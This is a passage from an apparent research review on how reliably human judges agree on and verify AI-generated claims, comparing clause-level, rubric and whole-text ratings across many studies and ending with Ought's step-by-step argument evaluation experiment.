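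Twenty-five units is a realistic number for a story summary. Krishna and colleagues say that a 24-word summary has two or three units, so the story summaries, which average 227 words, would have about 19 to 28. The low figures in the right-hand column could therefore have come from judges who disagreed a great deal about individual clauses.

Krishna and colleagues also report agreement clause by clause. On the stories, all three judges gave the same answer for 82 percent of clauses, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges) of 0.74. On the biomedical articles, all three matched for 74 percent, and kappa was 0.53. Three judges tossing coins would all match on 25 percent. People therefore agreed well about clauses from the stories but only moderately about those from the biomedical articles. Part of the gap in kappa comes from the mix of labels. Randolph's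 kappa, which assumes that two judges match half the time by chance whatever the mix, is 0.76 for the stories and 0.65 for the articles, a smaller gap.

The same figures make it possible to estimate how much of the improvement came from averaging. When three judges split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so a random pair disagreed on about 12 percent of the story clauses. This corresponds to an error of about 0.24 per clause, or 24 points out of 100, which is more than the 18.5 points for ratings of whole summaries. Over 25 clauses it shrinks to about 5. The comparison is hard on the clauses, since someone who can only answer yes or no can't be slightly wrong. But it suggests that the scores became steadier mainly because there were so many judgements behind each one. (The measured spread, 6.8, is a little above 5. Perhaps the summaries had fewer clauses than this, or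 some judges were stricter than others throughout.)

To save labour, they tried scoring each summary from a random half of its clauses. By the formula, halving the number of clauses should raise the spread by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or 41 percent, and the actual increase was 30 to 40 percent. When they used 30 percent of the clauses or fewer on the biomedical summaries, the clause scores varied more from judge to judge than the ratings of whole summaries did. Each judge received a different random sample, which adds some variation, but these results also show that the advantage depends on having plenty of clauses.

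Averaging would also reduce the spread of the whole-summary ratings. If raters' errors are independent, the average of seven ratings has a spread of 18.5/√7, or about 7 points, which is nearly the same as the clause method's spread on stories. On the biomedical articles, three raters would be enough for a spread similar to the clause method's.

The comparison also calls for care because the two kinds of judgement came from different people and used different scales. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary ratings that professional writers and editors had given in an earlier project. For the biomedical articles, they hired new people to rate whole summaries so that judging clauses wouldn't influence the ratings. Whole summaries were rated from 0 to 5, so one step equals 20 points out of 100. If two raters give a 4 and the third gives a 3, the standard deviation is more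 than 9 points, which is higher than the typical spread of 7.3 for clause scores.

For supervising AI systems, it matters whether the gain comes from judging clauses or from averaging the judgements. Someone who wants an overall score for a long report can use the average, where individual errors cancel out. A debate that narrows down to a single leaf depends on one judgement, so it doesn't get this benefit. The relevant figures for such a debate are the study's kappas of 0.74 and 0.53, but the study gives no kappa for whole summaries to compare them with.

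### The same judges on the same captions

A more recent study, *VISEXMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026), does give both. It pairs 600 images with their captions or, for AI-generated images, the prompts used to generate them. A language model split these texts into short claims, such as "black dog" and "dog lies on a patterned sofa". Annotators rated how well each image supported each claim, from 0 to 4, and how well the whole text matched the image, from 1 to 5. All seven annotators rated the same 30 images, which had 460 claims in total.

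In Roy and colleagues' study, splitting captions into claims did not improve agreement and may have slightly reduced it, even though the same people looked at the same pictures. Agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which counts a two-step disagreement as four times as serious as a one-step disagreement. The mean kappa across all 21 pairs of annotators was 0.602 for whole captions and 0.564 for claims.

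The effect of splitting captions into claims varied between annotators. One annotator agreed rather poorly with the other six about whole captions (average kappa 0.48) but agreed better with each of them about the claims (average 0.58). This person probably saw much the same things in the images as everyone else but combined them into an overall rating differently. The other six mostly disagreed more with each other about the details than about the whole captions, and their average kappa fell from 0.65 for captions to 0.56 for claims. Splitting may therefore help when people agree about the details but disagree about how much each one matters.

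The worked examples in the annotators' instructions suggest how people can disagree more about a small claim like "black dog" than about a whole caption. In one, the caption mentions a dog's front paws, which are hard to make out in the image. Someone rating the whole caption can ignore the paws, but someone rating the claim "front paws" has to decide, and the recommended answer was "cannot judge". In another, a dog wears a black beret that the caption calls red. The instructions give the claim "red beret" a 0 but "Shiba Inu wearing a red beret" a 2, because the dog is at least wearing a beret. A reasonable person could also give the second claim a 0. A graded scale brings back the problem of "partly supported" claims, which Min and colleagues tried to avoid by splitting sentences.

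The result isn't decisive. The kappa for whole captions is imprecise because it comes from only thirty captions. Kappa also tends to be lower when ratings cluster near the top of the scale, and the average claim across the full collection scored 3.35 out of 4. Finally, the annotators rated the claims and the caption in the same task, so rating about fifteen claims per image may have made their overall ratings more careful. If so, the list of claims helped people agree on the whole caption, even though they didn't agree any better on the individual claims.

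### Rubric items and overall grades

Long before anyone needed to evaluate AI systems, teachers had to choose whether to give an essay one grade or to mark it on each of a list of criteria and add up the marks.

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, asked three experts in language processing to judge AI systems' responses to instructions in two ways. The experts first gave each response an overall mark from 1 to 5, then answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. For an instruction to write hotel reviews, the questions included whether there were exactly ten reviews and whether each was one sentence long. The experts agreed with each other more when they used the questions than when they gave overall marks, particularly on the harder instructions.

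Before comparing the methods, however, Qin and colleagues turned the answers for each instruction into a single score, the share of requirements that the response met. The hard instructions had 6.3 requirements on average and the easy ones had 2.7, so averaging alone would produce a larger gain on the hard ones. The wording of the requirements probably helped too. Qin and colleagues wrote the hard instructions themselves, partly because the older, easy ones contained terms like "helpful", on which people rarely agree. Whether a questionnaire is helpful to hotel guests is a small question, but it is as vague as an overall mark. The experts had also read and marked every response before they answered the questions, which may have brought their answers closer together.

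*Consultation Checklists* (2022), a study of computer-written notes on medical consultations, also reports that annotators using a checklist agreed much more on the number of errors in a note than annotators in an earlier study without one. It warns that the two studies used different data and different numbers of annotators, so the checklist may not be the reason.

The averaging effect is easiest to see in marks for student work. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, analysed human marks for 631 short German texts by students of economics and medicine. Between two and five trained raters had marked each text against a list of criteria. The table shows their agreement on one task, which asked for arguments for and against using personalised nudges to save energy:

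| What the raters judged | Scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the text refers to the problem | yes or no | 0.65 |
| Whether it has arguments on both sides | yes or no | 0.40 |
| How many arguments it gives | 0 to 4 | 0.31 |
| How coherent it is | 0 to 3 | 0.30 |
| Whether its economic argument is coherent | yes or no | 0.17 |
| Whether it reaches a clear conclusion | yes or no | 0.04 |
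| The average score | 0 to 1 | 0.65 |

The raters hardly agreed at all on whether a text had a clear conclusion, but their average scores agreed about as well as their answers to the easiest question in the table. Across all eight tasks, alpha for the average was between 0.57 and 0.75. No rater gave a holistic grade. The average came from the same disputed items, so one would expect its alpha to be higher because errors partly cancel. The higher alpha therefore need not mean, as Baumartz and colleagues suggest, that raters who disagree on the criteria agree more on a holistic assessment.

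One criterion, coherence, comes close to a judgement of the whole text, since a rater has to consider all of it. In the four economics tasks, the mean alpha was 0.45 for coherence and 0.35 for the yes-or-no questions, excluding one that screened for whether the student had made a serious attempt. Coherence isn't the sum of the other criteria, so this doesn't show that the whole is easier to judge than the parts. But being narrow and having only two answers wasn't enough to make raters agree more on the yes-or-no questions.

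Splitting a judgement into parts can also raise agreement on only some of those parts. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators read pairs of AI responses and gave separate ratings for how similar they were overall, in form, and in meaning. They agreed more on form (alpha 0.61) than on overall similarity (0.37), but slightly less on meaning (0.33).

The study also showed annotators some pairs a second time, after a long gap and with the responses in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating of meaning in 19 of 24 cases, compared with 16 of 24 for overall similarity, and were never off by more than one point. So each annotator had a fairly stable idea of when two texts mean the same thing, but that idea differed between annotators.

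Averaging doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. If judges differ in strictness with a standard deviation of $b$, on top of a random error of $\sigma$ per item, the spread of their averages is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

which never falls below $b$, however many items there are. With $b$ at 5 points and $\sigma$ at 40, it is 9.4 points for 25 items and 6.4 for 100. Baumartz and colleagues also suspect that some of their raters differed systematically, because the low agreement on several criteria in the energy task came mainly from one person.

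Graders can agree quite well about a whole text when they share a scale and have practised using it. The annotators in *ICLE++* (2026) gave each essay an overall quality mark in half-point steps, and their agreement was 0.755, which the study describes as substantial. They gave the same mark to 59 percent of the essays and differed by half a point on another 36 percent. The annotators thought a description of each half-point mark would have helped them agree even more.

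Nearly all of these studies also gave every judge the same list of items, so their agreement figures leave out any disagreement about what should be on the list. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a test of AI systems on business cases, annotators independently wrote rubrics for the same tasks. The rubrics had 10.7 items on average, and two rubrics for the same task typically differed by 3.6 items. When annotators marked answers, 46.7 percent of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

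### Where people do agree about small claims

Still, some studies find very high agreement on small claims, and these studies use fairly similar material.

Min and colleagues had two fact-checkers label the same claims from a tenth of their biographies. The labels matched for 96 percent of the claims from InstructGPT, 90 percent of those from ChatGPT and 88 percent of those from PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues report no kappa, but if both fact-checkers used "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant" in the overall proportions, it would be roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73 respectively. The last figure is about the same as for the clauses from stories. The study shows that agreement on the claims was high, but not that splitting the biographies raised it, because nobody rated whole biographies.

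Min and colleagues deliberately chose material that was easy to check. The fact-checker usually has to find one statement in one article and compare a name, a date or a job. Fact-checkers agreed least on claims from PerplexityAI, the system that searched the web, possibly because it often copied what it found, including opinions. For example, they disagreed about its claim that Chadwick Boseman became an African American pioneer, which echoed a journalist's tribute quoted on Wikipedia.

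They also disagreed about more ordinary claims. One biography said the cricketer Jack Leach made his Test debut for England in March 2018. Wikipedia said he joined the squad on 16 March and made his debut in the second Test, but didn't give the date of that match. Whether that supports the claim depends on how much a fact-checker is willing to infer.

The medical students' texts show the same contrast within a single task, which was to explain what was wrong with someone who had circulation problems after a spider bite. Raters answered yes-or-no questions about each text. On six questions about whether the text mentioned a particular therapy or measure, their alpha ranged from 0.59 to 0.93. On two questions about whether it explained which organs and systems the bite affected, alpha was 0.46 and −0.02, the second slightly worse than chance. Raters can look for the name of a treatment, but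 they have to decide for themselves how much counts as an explanation. The pattern has exceptions. In a task about a toddler's ear infection, the raters barely agreed on whether students had identified the most likely diagnosis, with an alpha of 0.12.

High agreement can also take a lot of work. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, 2026), two annotators split the speech in 60 health videos into 1,191 claims and labelled each one. They agreed on 92 percent of the splitting. Kappa was 0.83 for a claim's topic and 0.80 for whether it was positive, negative or neutral. Splitting, labelling and settling the differences took around 400 person-hours, or about 20 minutes per claim. The annotators labelled what the speaker was saying and did not have to judge whether it was true, for example whether testosterone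 therapy improves mood.

Judging a small claim can still require a lot of reading. In *TRACE Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems play a role, seven annotators judged whether a system had completed each of 600 checklist items, and they reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73. For each item, they were given the whole dialogue and a description of the role. Krishna and colleagues asked five of their clause judges whether highlighted passages from the source would have been enough. Nearly all said they needed to read the entire document, and one said the highlights sometimes left out details such as a character's name.

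Krishna and colleagues also tested directly whether highlighted passages help judges. They planted errors in 50 clauses, by swapping names or adding a "not", and mixed them with 50 unaltered clauses. Judges were right about 93 percent of the clauses without highlights and 92 percent with them, even when the researchers had chosen the passages by hand. Highlights saved time on the first few clauses of a summary, but after that the judges knew the story well enough to manage without them.

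These judges were freelancers with professional writing experience who had passed an entry test with planted errors. Krishna and colleagues had first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers with high approval ratings. On the entry test, the crowdworkers were right 62 percent of the time, when guessing would have given about 50 percent, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.15. The freelancers were right 90 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Both groups checked short clauses against the same kind of story, so the difference must have come from the people, and the clauses weren't simple enough for the crowdworkers to judge reliably.

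## Do experts judge hard claims reliably?

Krishna and colleagues' freelancers needed no special knowledge, because every answer was in the story. Claims about current politics or recent science are harder to judge, because the judge has to find the evidence first, the sources may conflict, and the wording often leaves room for argument. A supervisor would presumably give such claims to specialists. In 2026, one project measured how often specialists agree on them, and another measured how often specialists are right.

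### Fact-checkers on the news

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher et al., 2026) tests how well AI systems answer questions about politics and current events. An AI model first listed every potentially checkable claim in each answer. It then kept only the claims that made sense alone, were specific enough to check, contained a single assertion and preserved the meaning of the answer. Researchers use much the same criteria to judge whether a split is good. Specialists with fact-checking experience looked for evidence and marked each claim true or false. They also had the original question, the full answer and its date.

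The specialists' alpha was 0.47 on about 200 claims that the team used to develop its method, and 0.39 on about 300 new ones. In the same project, specialists made several other kinds of judgement. The table shows their agreement on new material:

| What the specialists judged | Possible labels | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What type of source an answer cites | six types | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
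| Whether the whole answer is politically neutral | yes or no | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Whether a state controls the cited outlet | yes or no | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Which way an answer leans | left, right or neither | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |
| Whether a single claim is true | true or false | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

The specialists agreed more about whether a whole answer was neutral than about whether one sentence in it was true, even though neutrality sounds more like a matter of opinion. This is probably because they had detailed rules for neutrality. A flowchart sorted questions by type and gave each type its own standards. Revised guidelines also improved agreement about sources, raising alpha from 0.74 to 0.82 on the development material.

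Suppose each judge called one claim in five false, roughly the share of unsupported claims in the test set. Two judges answering at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of claims. An alpha of 0.39 means that actual disagreement was 61 percent of that, so two judges would have given opposite answers on about 20 percent of claims. They would have agreed on only about a third of the claims that at least one of them called false.

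The specialists also recorded their reasons, so Wilde and colleagues could examine why they differed. Mostly they agreed about the facts and disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that, as of 11 May 2026, "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Probably nobody has counted how many do, so one judge might accept a run of speeches at the General Assembly as enough, while another might want a list of at least 97 of the UN's 193 members.

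Under an existing rule for doubtful cases, judges were to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and true if it was ambiguous or open to legitimate dispute. In theory, that settles "most states", since both judges can call it doubtful and mark it true. But they can still disagree about whether a contradiction is clear.

The rule also lets careless claims through. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an automated checker had called false and the specialists had called true. In 60 percent of them, the checker was right or the claim had a real problem. One answer, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Some of the specialists' "true" labels therefore meant little more than "not clearly false". The review doesn't give the specialists' overall error rate, because it covered only claims the checker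 had called false.

### What a short claim leaves open

A claim can look precise and still have several answers. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) survey the use of logic and automated proof in fact-checking, and they take as an example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." The sentence makes sense alone and seems to carry one piece of information. Before anyone can check it, though, someone has to make at least four choices:

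| What the claim leaves open | Some possible readings | The reading that Kekatos and colleagues fix |
|---|---|---|
| Population | people registered as unemployed, or everyone looking for work | the registered labour force |
| Interval | January to December, or the average for 2025 against the average for 2024 | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Measure | the number of people or the rate, with or without seasonal adjustment | the seasonally adjusted rate |
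| Data version | the first published figures, or a later revision | a particular release from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office |

Two judges can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake if they use different measures. Suppose Cyprus began the year with 25,000 unemployed people in a labour force of 500,000 and ended it with 23,400 in a labour force of 520,000. The unemployment rate fell from 5.0 to 4.5 percent, a drop of 10 percent (or half a percentage point), but the number of unemployed people fell by only 6.4 percent. A judge who looks up the rate marks the claim true, while one who looks up the number of people marks it false.

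Once someone has made all four choices, the check takes two figures and one calculation, and anyone can repeat it. Kekatos and colleagues point out that decontextualisation, as decomposers usually do it, doesn't fix the population, the interval, the measure or the data version, or set a threshold for "most". Professional fact-checkers settle these things by hand before they gather evidence. Among 121 works on formal methods and related standards, Kekatos and colleagues found none that formally specified how to settle them.

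The same problem occurs outside statistics. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, started from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Crowdworkers turned the questions into about 11,000 claims and compared each one with the sections of a Wikipedia article. For 15 percent of the claims in this collection, later published as AmbiFC, some sections supported the claim and others refuted it, usually because the claim didn't specify a place or time. For instance, "the legal drinking age is 18" is true in the UK but false in the US.

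The truth of other claims in the collection depends on what the person asking wants to know. One is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild, and the evidence is that sweet sausage has added basil. A cook substituting one for the other would probably accept the claim, but someone with a basil allergy wouldn't. The people who typed these questions weren't trying to trick anyone, so a supervisor should expect the same vagueness in ordinary AI output.

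One remedy is to rewrite the ambiguous claim. *Dis2Dis* (Staliunaite and Vlachos, 2025) argues that explaining an ambiguity is more useful than giving a verdict on which people genuinely disagree. Its method edits the claim to specify a reading that the evidence clearly supports, so "the legal drinking age is 18" might become "the legal drinking age in the UK is 18". That would help a reader who wants to know what is true, but it is riskier for someone supervising an AI system, because the method looks for a true reading. If the system had told a teenager in Ohio that the drinking age is 18, the rewritten claim would be judged true even though the teenager had been misinformed.

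### Would more judges settle it?

The usual response to disagreement is to ask more people and take the majority view or the average. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), tested whether this is justified for everyday inferences. They showed each of 500 pairs of short sentences to 50 crowdworkers, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. After the researchers removed unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

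If people disagree only because of random slips, their ratings should form a single bell curve around the right answer. If they understand the sentences in two different ways, the ratings will have two humps, and the average may fall between them, where few ratings lie. For each sentence pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings.

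One curve was enough to fit the ratings for most pairs, but about 20 percent had a substantial second group of ratings. The extra curves generally predicted the held-back ratings better, so these divisions weren't due to chance in who answered. In one example, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Asking another fifty people about that pair would only measure the size of each group more precisely.

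Giving people more context didn't make them agree more either. In a second experiment, the researchers changed one word in a Wikipedia sentence and asked whether the new sentence followed from the original. Raters saw only the two words, the two sentences, or the whole original paragraph. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. For instance, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that the boating ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group stayed neutral.

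Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this experiment exploratory, and longer texts may simply have tired the raters. They suggest that people with little context fall back on the same default reading. If that is right, judges may agree about a leaf shown without context partly because they make the same assumption about it, which may not be what the writer meant.

These raters were crowdworkers with light instructions, and they judged what follows from a sentence rather than looking up facts. The 20 percent is therefore not an estimate for professional fact-checkers, who can agree on definitions in advance. Judges can also agree on a claim that has two readings. In one item from *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), 82 of 100 annotators accepted that technological advancement means advancement in electronics, although technology can advance in other ways.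 Three judges drawn at random from such a group would all say yes about 55 percent of the time (0.82³), and their agreement would hide the ambiguity.

More recently, *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposed writing out the different readings of a claim and judging each one separately. This seems better for a supervisor than picking the reading that the evidence supports, because it shows when the verdict depends on the reading. But it increases the number of leaves to judge, and somebody has to think of all the readings.

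### Specialists and planted errors

Many claims have one clear answer, but a specialist can still get it wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this on long research reports written by AI systems that search and summarise the literature. They recruited PhD students with first-author publications in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each student wrote six questions within their own speciality, and three AI systems answered two questions each. The student then chose the report from each system that they felt most confident about checking. The main test used 15 reports, so there were apparently only five specialists.

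The specialists judged about 40 items from each report. In choosing these items, the researchers favoured sentences that mattered to the report's argument and sentences that an automated checker marked as doubtful. Specialists could read the whole report and search the literature, and they received full pay only if they passed a hidden quality check.

Huang and colleagues used whole sentences as the unit and counted a sentence as supported only if every part of it was. They avoided splitting sentences because a poor split could add errors, so their result is not direct evidence about atomic claims. In the final two-way labels, they counted a sentence with inconclusive evidence as unsupported, which is the opposite of how Wilde and colleagues treated doubt. "Most states" would therefore probably pass Wilde's test and fail Huang's.

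Among the ordinary sentences, the researchers hid 143 known-answer claims. For 23 of these, they chose narrow statements that the cited source clearly supported. They made the other 120 by putting an error into a genuine sentence from a report. Three examples, shortened here, give an idea of the difficulty:

| Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Guo's paper shows how certain genetic elements amplify antibiotic resistance, and Forsberg's says that resistance genes native to soil move less | The same two findings, with Guo's and Forsberg's names swapped |
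| About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | About one per 300 |
| Persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores in language learners, along with motivation and age | Persistence was the primary factor, with little influence from motivation or age |

The specialists were right about 60.8 percent of the known-answer claims, although they had reported high confidence. Somebody who answered "unsupported" every time, without reading anything, would have been right about 120 of the 143, or 84 percent. (Huang and colleagues give the intended ratio as one supported claim to four unsupported, which would make it 80 percent.)

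That comparison is too harsh on the specialists, because they had no way of knowing that most of the hidden claims were false. Only 27 percent of the other sentences in the test were unsupported, so rejecting everything would have worked badly there. Because the hidden set had so few true claims, the 60.8 percent mostly reflects how many planted errors the specialists caught.

The published figures imply that the specialists caught between 53 and 73 percent of the 120 planted errors. Their score of 60.8 percent means they judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly. If they got all 23 true claims right, they caught 64 errors, and if they got all 23 wrong, they caught 87. The share was probably nearer 53 percent, because the true claims were chosen to be easy to confirm.

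A specialist could miss nearly half the false sentences in an ordinary report and still have respectable overall accuracy. If 27 percent of the sentences are false, and she accepts every true one and catches 53 percent of the false ones, she would judge about 87 percent of the sentences correctly.

The specialists probably made most of these mistakes because they missed something, not because they disagreed about standards. About a month after the experiment, the researchers showed them the known-answer claims and explained how the claims had been made. The specialists then accepted 99.3 percent of the intended labels. In the news study, by contrast, judges often applied different standards to the same facts.

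Breaking the sentences into smaller claims would have helped with some of the errors. The sentence about Guo and Forsberg splits into two claims, and a judge can check each by opening one paper. The sentence about persistence is harder to break up usefully, because the error is largely in the word "primary".

The researchers' own trial run suggests other causes. A single difficult claim could take hours to check, and annotators' attention faded over a long report. Even a small mismatch in expertise slowed people down and led to more errors. The researchers give the example of a specialist in training language models by trial and error who has to check a report on how those models look up documents. People supervising an AI system that can write on any topic will often face that kind of mismatch.

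### Experts as auditors

Huang and colleagues argue that experts do much better when they review someone else's reasoning than when they start from scratch. In their procedure, an AI checker judges each sentence and, if it disagrees with the recorded label, submits its verdict with reasons and evidence. The expert then changes the label if they find the checker's verdict better supported. The experts did this three times, with a stronger checker each time. The researchers told the experts that both they and the checkers made mistakes, but not how accurate the checkers were. Accuracy on the claims with known answers rose from 60.8 percent to 80.4, then 85.3, then 90.9.

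The paper breaks down what happened to the known-answer claims when specialists saw a checker's verdict. The shares match the accuracy after the first audit:

| Specialist at first | AI checker | Specialist afterwards | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 44.8% |
| wrong | right | right (corrected) | 22.4% |
| right | wrong | right (resisted) | 13.3% |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 11.2% |
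| wrong | right | wrong | 5.6% |
| right | wrong | wrong (misled) | 2.8% |

Across all rows, the checker was right on 72.7 percent of the claims, so the specialist and the checker together did better than either alone. When only the checker was right, the specialists changed their minds in 32 of 40 cases, and when only they were right, they kept their answer in 19 of 23, so they weren't simply deferring to the checker.

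The expert and the checker were both wrong on 16 claims, and the experts corrected none of them. The procedure makes this likely, because an expert revisits a claim only if the checker disputes its label, which doesn't happen when both make the same mistake.

The specialists and the checker were both wrong on 11.2 percent of the claims. If their errors were unrelated, the expected figure would be 39.2 percent of 27.3 percent, or 10.7 percent. This closeness to chance is a large part of why the audit worked so well, because a checker that tended to miss the same things as the specialists would have corrected fewer of their mistakes.

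By the last round, the specialists judged 130 of the 143 claims correctly (90.9 percent). With only 13 mistakes, they must have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, or 89 percent, compared with at most 73 percent at the start, so they did improve at catching errors. The test provides much weaker evidence about false alarms, because all 13 mistakes could have been rejections of the 23 true claims.

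Some of the improvement may have come from the specialists taking a second look rather than from the checkers' reasoning, because the specialists saw the same claims again in each round and no comparison group rechecked its work without AI help. It is also unclear how much the humans added by the end, since AI systems that audited one another also did better than the audited system had done alone. The best evidence that people contributed comes from the first audit, in which the specialists correctly overruled the checker 19 times.

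The three audits together took only 34.5 percent of the specialists' time, and the initial labelling took the rest. As the labels improved, the number of claims needing attention fell from 361 in the first audit to 247 in the second and 182 in the third. However, nobody had designed these checkers to mislead, so the result doesn't show how well experts resist a persuasive argument for a wrong verdict.

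### Errors that every judge makes

If the checker had made all the same mistakes as the specialists, the two would have agreed perfectly and the audit would have corrected nothing. Human judges on a panel can also share mistakes, and agreement statistics can't detect this.

Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are true and 20 are false. Every judge marks the same 12 false claims as true, perhaps because the first page that anyone finds about each one repeats the error, and judges the other 88 claims correctly. The judges agree on all 100 claims, so alpha is 1, even though they accepted 12 of the 20 false claims. Adding more judges who make the same mistakes would change neither alpha nor the number of errors.

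If judges are also right 88 percent of the time but make their mistakes independently, two of them agree on only 0.88² + 0.12² = 79 percent of claims. Yet a majority of three is right about 96 percent of the time, because when one judge is wrong, the other two usually outvote them. A supervisor who chose a panel by agreement alone would pick the first one, whose verdicts are less accurate.

Judges can also come to share an error by talking to each other or reading each other's answers. In their trial run, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first annotator, which increased agreement but not accuracy.

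Labels that human annotators have settled on can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues ran their best checker on three older collections and examined its disagreements with the published labels. In Wang and colleagues' *Factcheck-Bench*, the checker disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and Huang's team attributed 32 of those disagreements to faulty labels or ambiguous claims. For example, *Factcheck-Bench* labels as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. It also labels as true the claim that "Lawson" was first established in 1975, which fits the Japanese company but not the American dairy store that the name comes from.

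Huang and colleagues judged those disputes themselves, and they had an interest in their checker being right. For ExpertQA, a collection of answers to specialists' questions, they used outside experts. Those experts saw neither the old label nor the checker's verdict, and they sided with the checker on 28 of 30 disputed claims. The experts could use search engines and language models, which may have led them to the same evidence as the checker. In all three collections, the researchers looked only at claims where the checker disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any error that the annotators and the checker had both made.

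Known-answer claims can expose errors that judges share because the labels don't come from the judges. If every specialist accepts the sentence with Guo's and Forsberg's names swapped, the score falls even though they all agree. But the person writing the test has to know the right answer, as they do when they swap two names, so they can't knowingly plant a mistake that they and the rest of the field believe.

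## Can people judge an argument when each sees only one step?

Huang's specialists missed many errors even though they could read the whole report around every sentence they checked. In factored cognition, a judge sees only one step of an argument, without the other steps or the document the argument is about. In July 2018, Ought (2018) was planning to find out how much harder it is to divide up a task with "true isolation" than to have one person do all the splitting and answering.

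Ought published the most direct test so far, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in January 2020. Its judges assessed claims about film reviews they had not read.

### How the film test worked

In each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen film review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The experts were Ought employees whose only special knowledge came from reading the review. They had to be at least 90 percent sure that the claim was true, or at least 90 percent sure that it was false, and their opinion counted as the right answer.

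The same expert wrote subclaims to support the root claim, even if it was false, and chose quotations from the review to support each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose rebuttal quotations to show that a step didn't hold or that a supporting quotation was out of context.

Each person judging these trees did one of two jobs. Some saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and said how likely the root claim would be if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and said how likely the subclaim was. Both groups answered with a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 100 percent.

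Ought also tested two simpler versions, one with the root claim alone and one with the root claim and a few quotations. In the version with quotations, judges saw at most 200 characters on each side, or about 35 words. The main analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgements:

| | Root claim alone | Root claim with quotations | Tree with subclaims |
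|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in all | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Steps per tree | 1 | 1 | 4.2 on average |
| Judgements | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |

At least four people judged each step. To combine their credences, Ought chose a percentile and a threshold. The 50th percentile is the middle credence, and the 1st is very nearly the lowest. A step passed if the credence at the chosen percentile was above the threshold, and a tree passed only if all its steps passed.

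These two choices matter a great deal. Suppose seven judges give a step credences of 15, 55, 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90 percent. Under three settings that Ought tried, the verdicts would be:

| Percentile | Credence at that percentile | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 17.4% | 23% | fails |
| 25th | 57.5% | 50% | passes |
| 50th | 70% | 75% | fails |

### How well the judges did

Judges who saw only the root claim did no better than chance. Their median credence was 50 percent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between "true" and "false", they got 20 of 51 claims right. So they couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge or from the wording.

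The judges did better under some settings when they had an argument to read. The table gives precision (the share of accepted claims that were true), recall (the share of true claims that were accepted) and accuracy. The counts for the last three rows were calculated from the published rates.

| Version | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
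|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root alone | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| With quotations | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| With subclaims | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| With subclaims | 1st, 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| With subclaims | 25th, 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| With subclaims | 50th, 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 60% | 25% | 55% |

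(The first two rows add up to 51 trees, apparently because they include two that lacked enough judgements for the full analysis.)

The third row shows the main result. Only one of the 11 accepted claims was false, but 14 of the 24 true claims were rejected. This suits a supervisor who, like Ought, mainly wants to avoid approving false claims. However, Ought chose this setting after seeing the data, by searching for the one that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 percent.

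Such a search can be misleading. The judges in the top row had no evidence, yet the search still found a setting with perfect precision, which accepted only two claims that happened to be true. With the subclaims, moving from the best setting to the 50th percentile and a threshold of 75 percent lowers accuracy from 69 to 55 percent. Rejecting every claim would give an accuracy of 51 percent.

The sample is also small, at 49 trees. The standard 95 percent confidence interval is about 56 to 80 percent for the accuracy of 69 percent, and about 62 to 98 percent for the precision of 91 percent, which is based on only 11 accepted claims. Neither interval accounts for the choice of setting, so the real uncertainty is larger.

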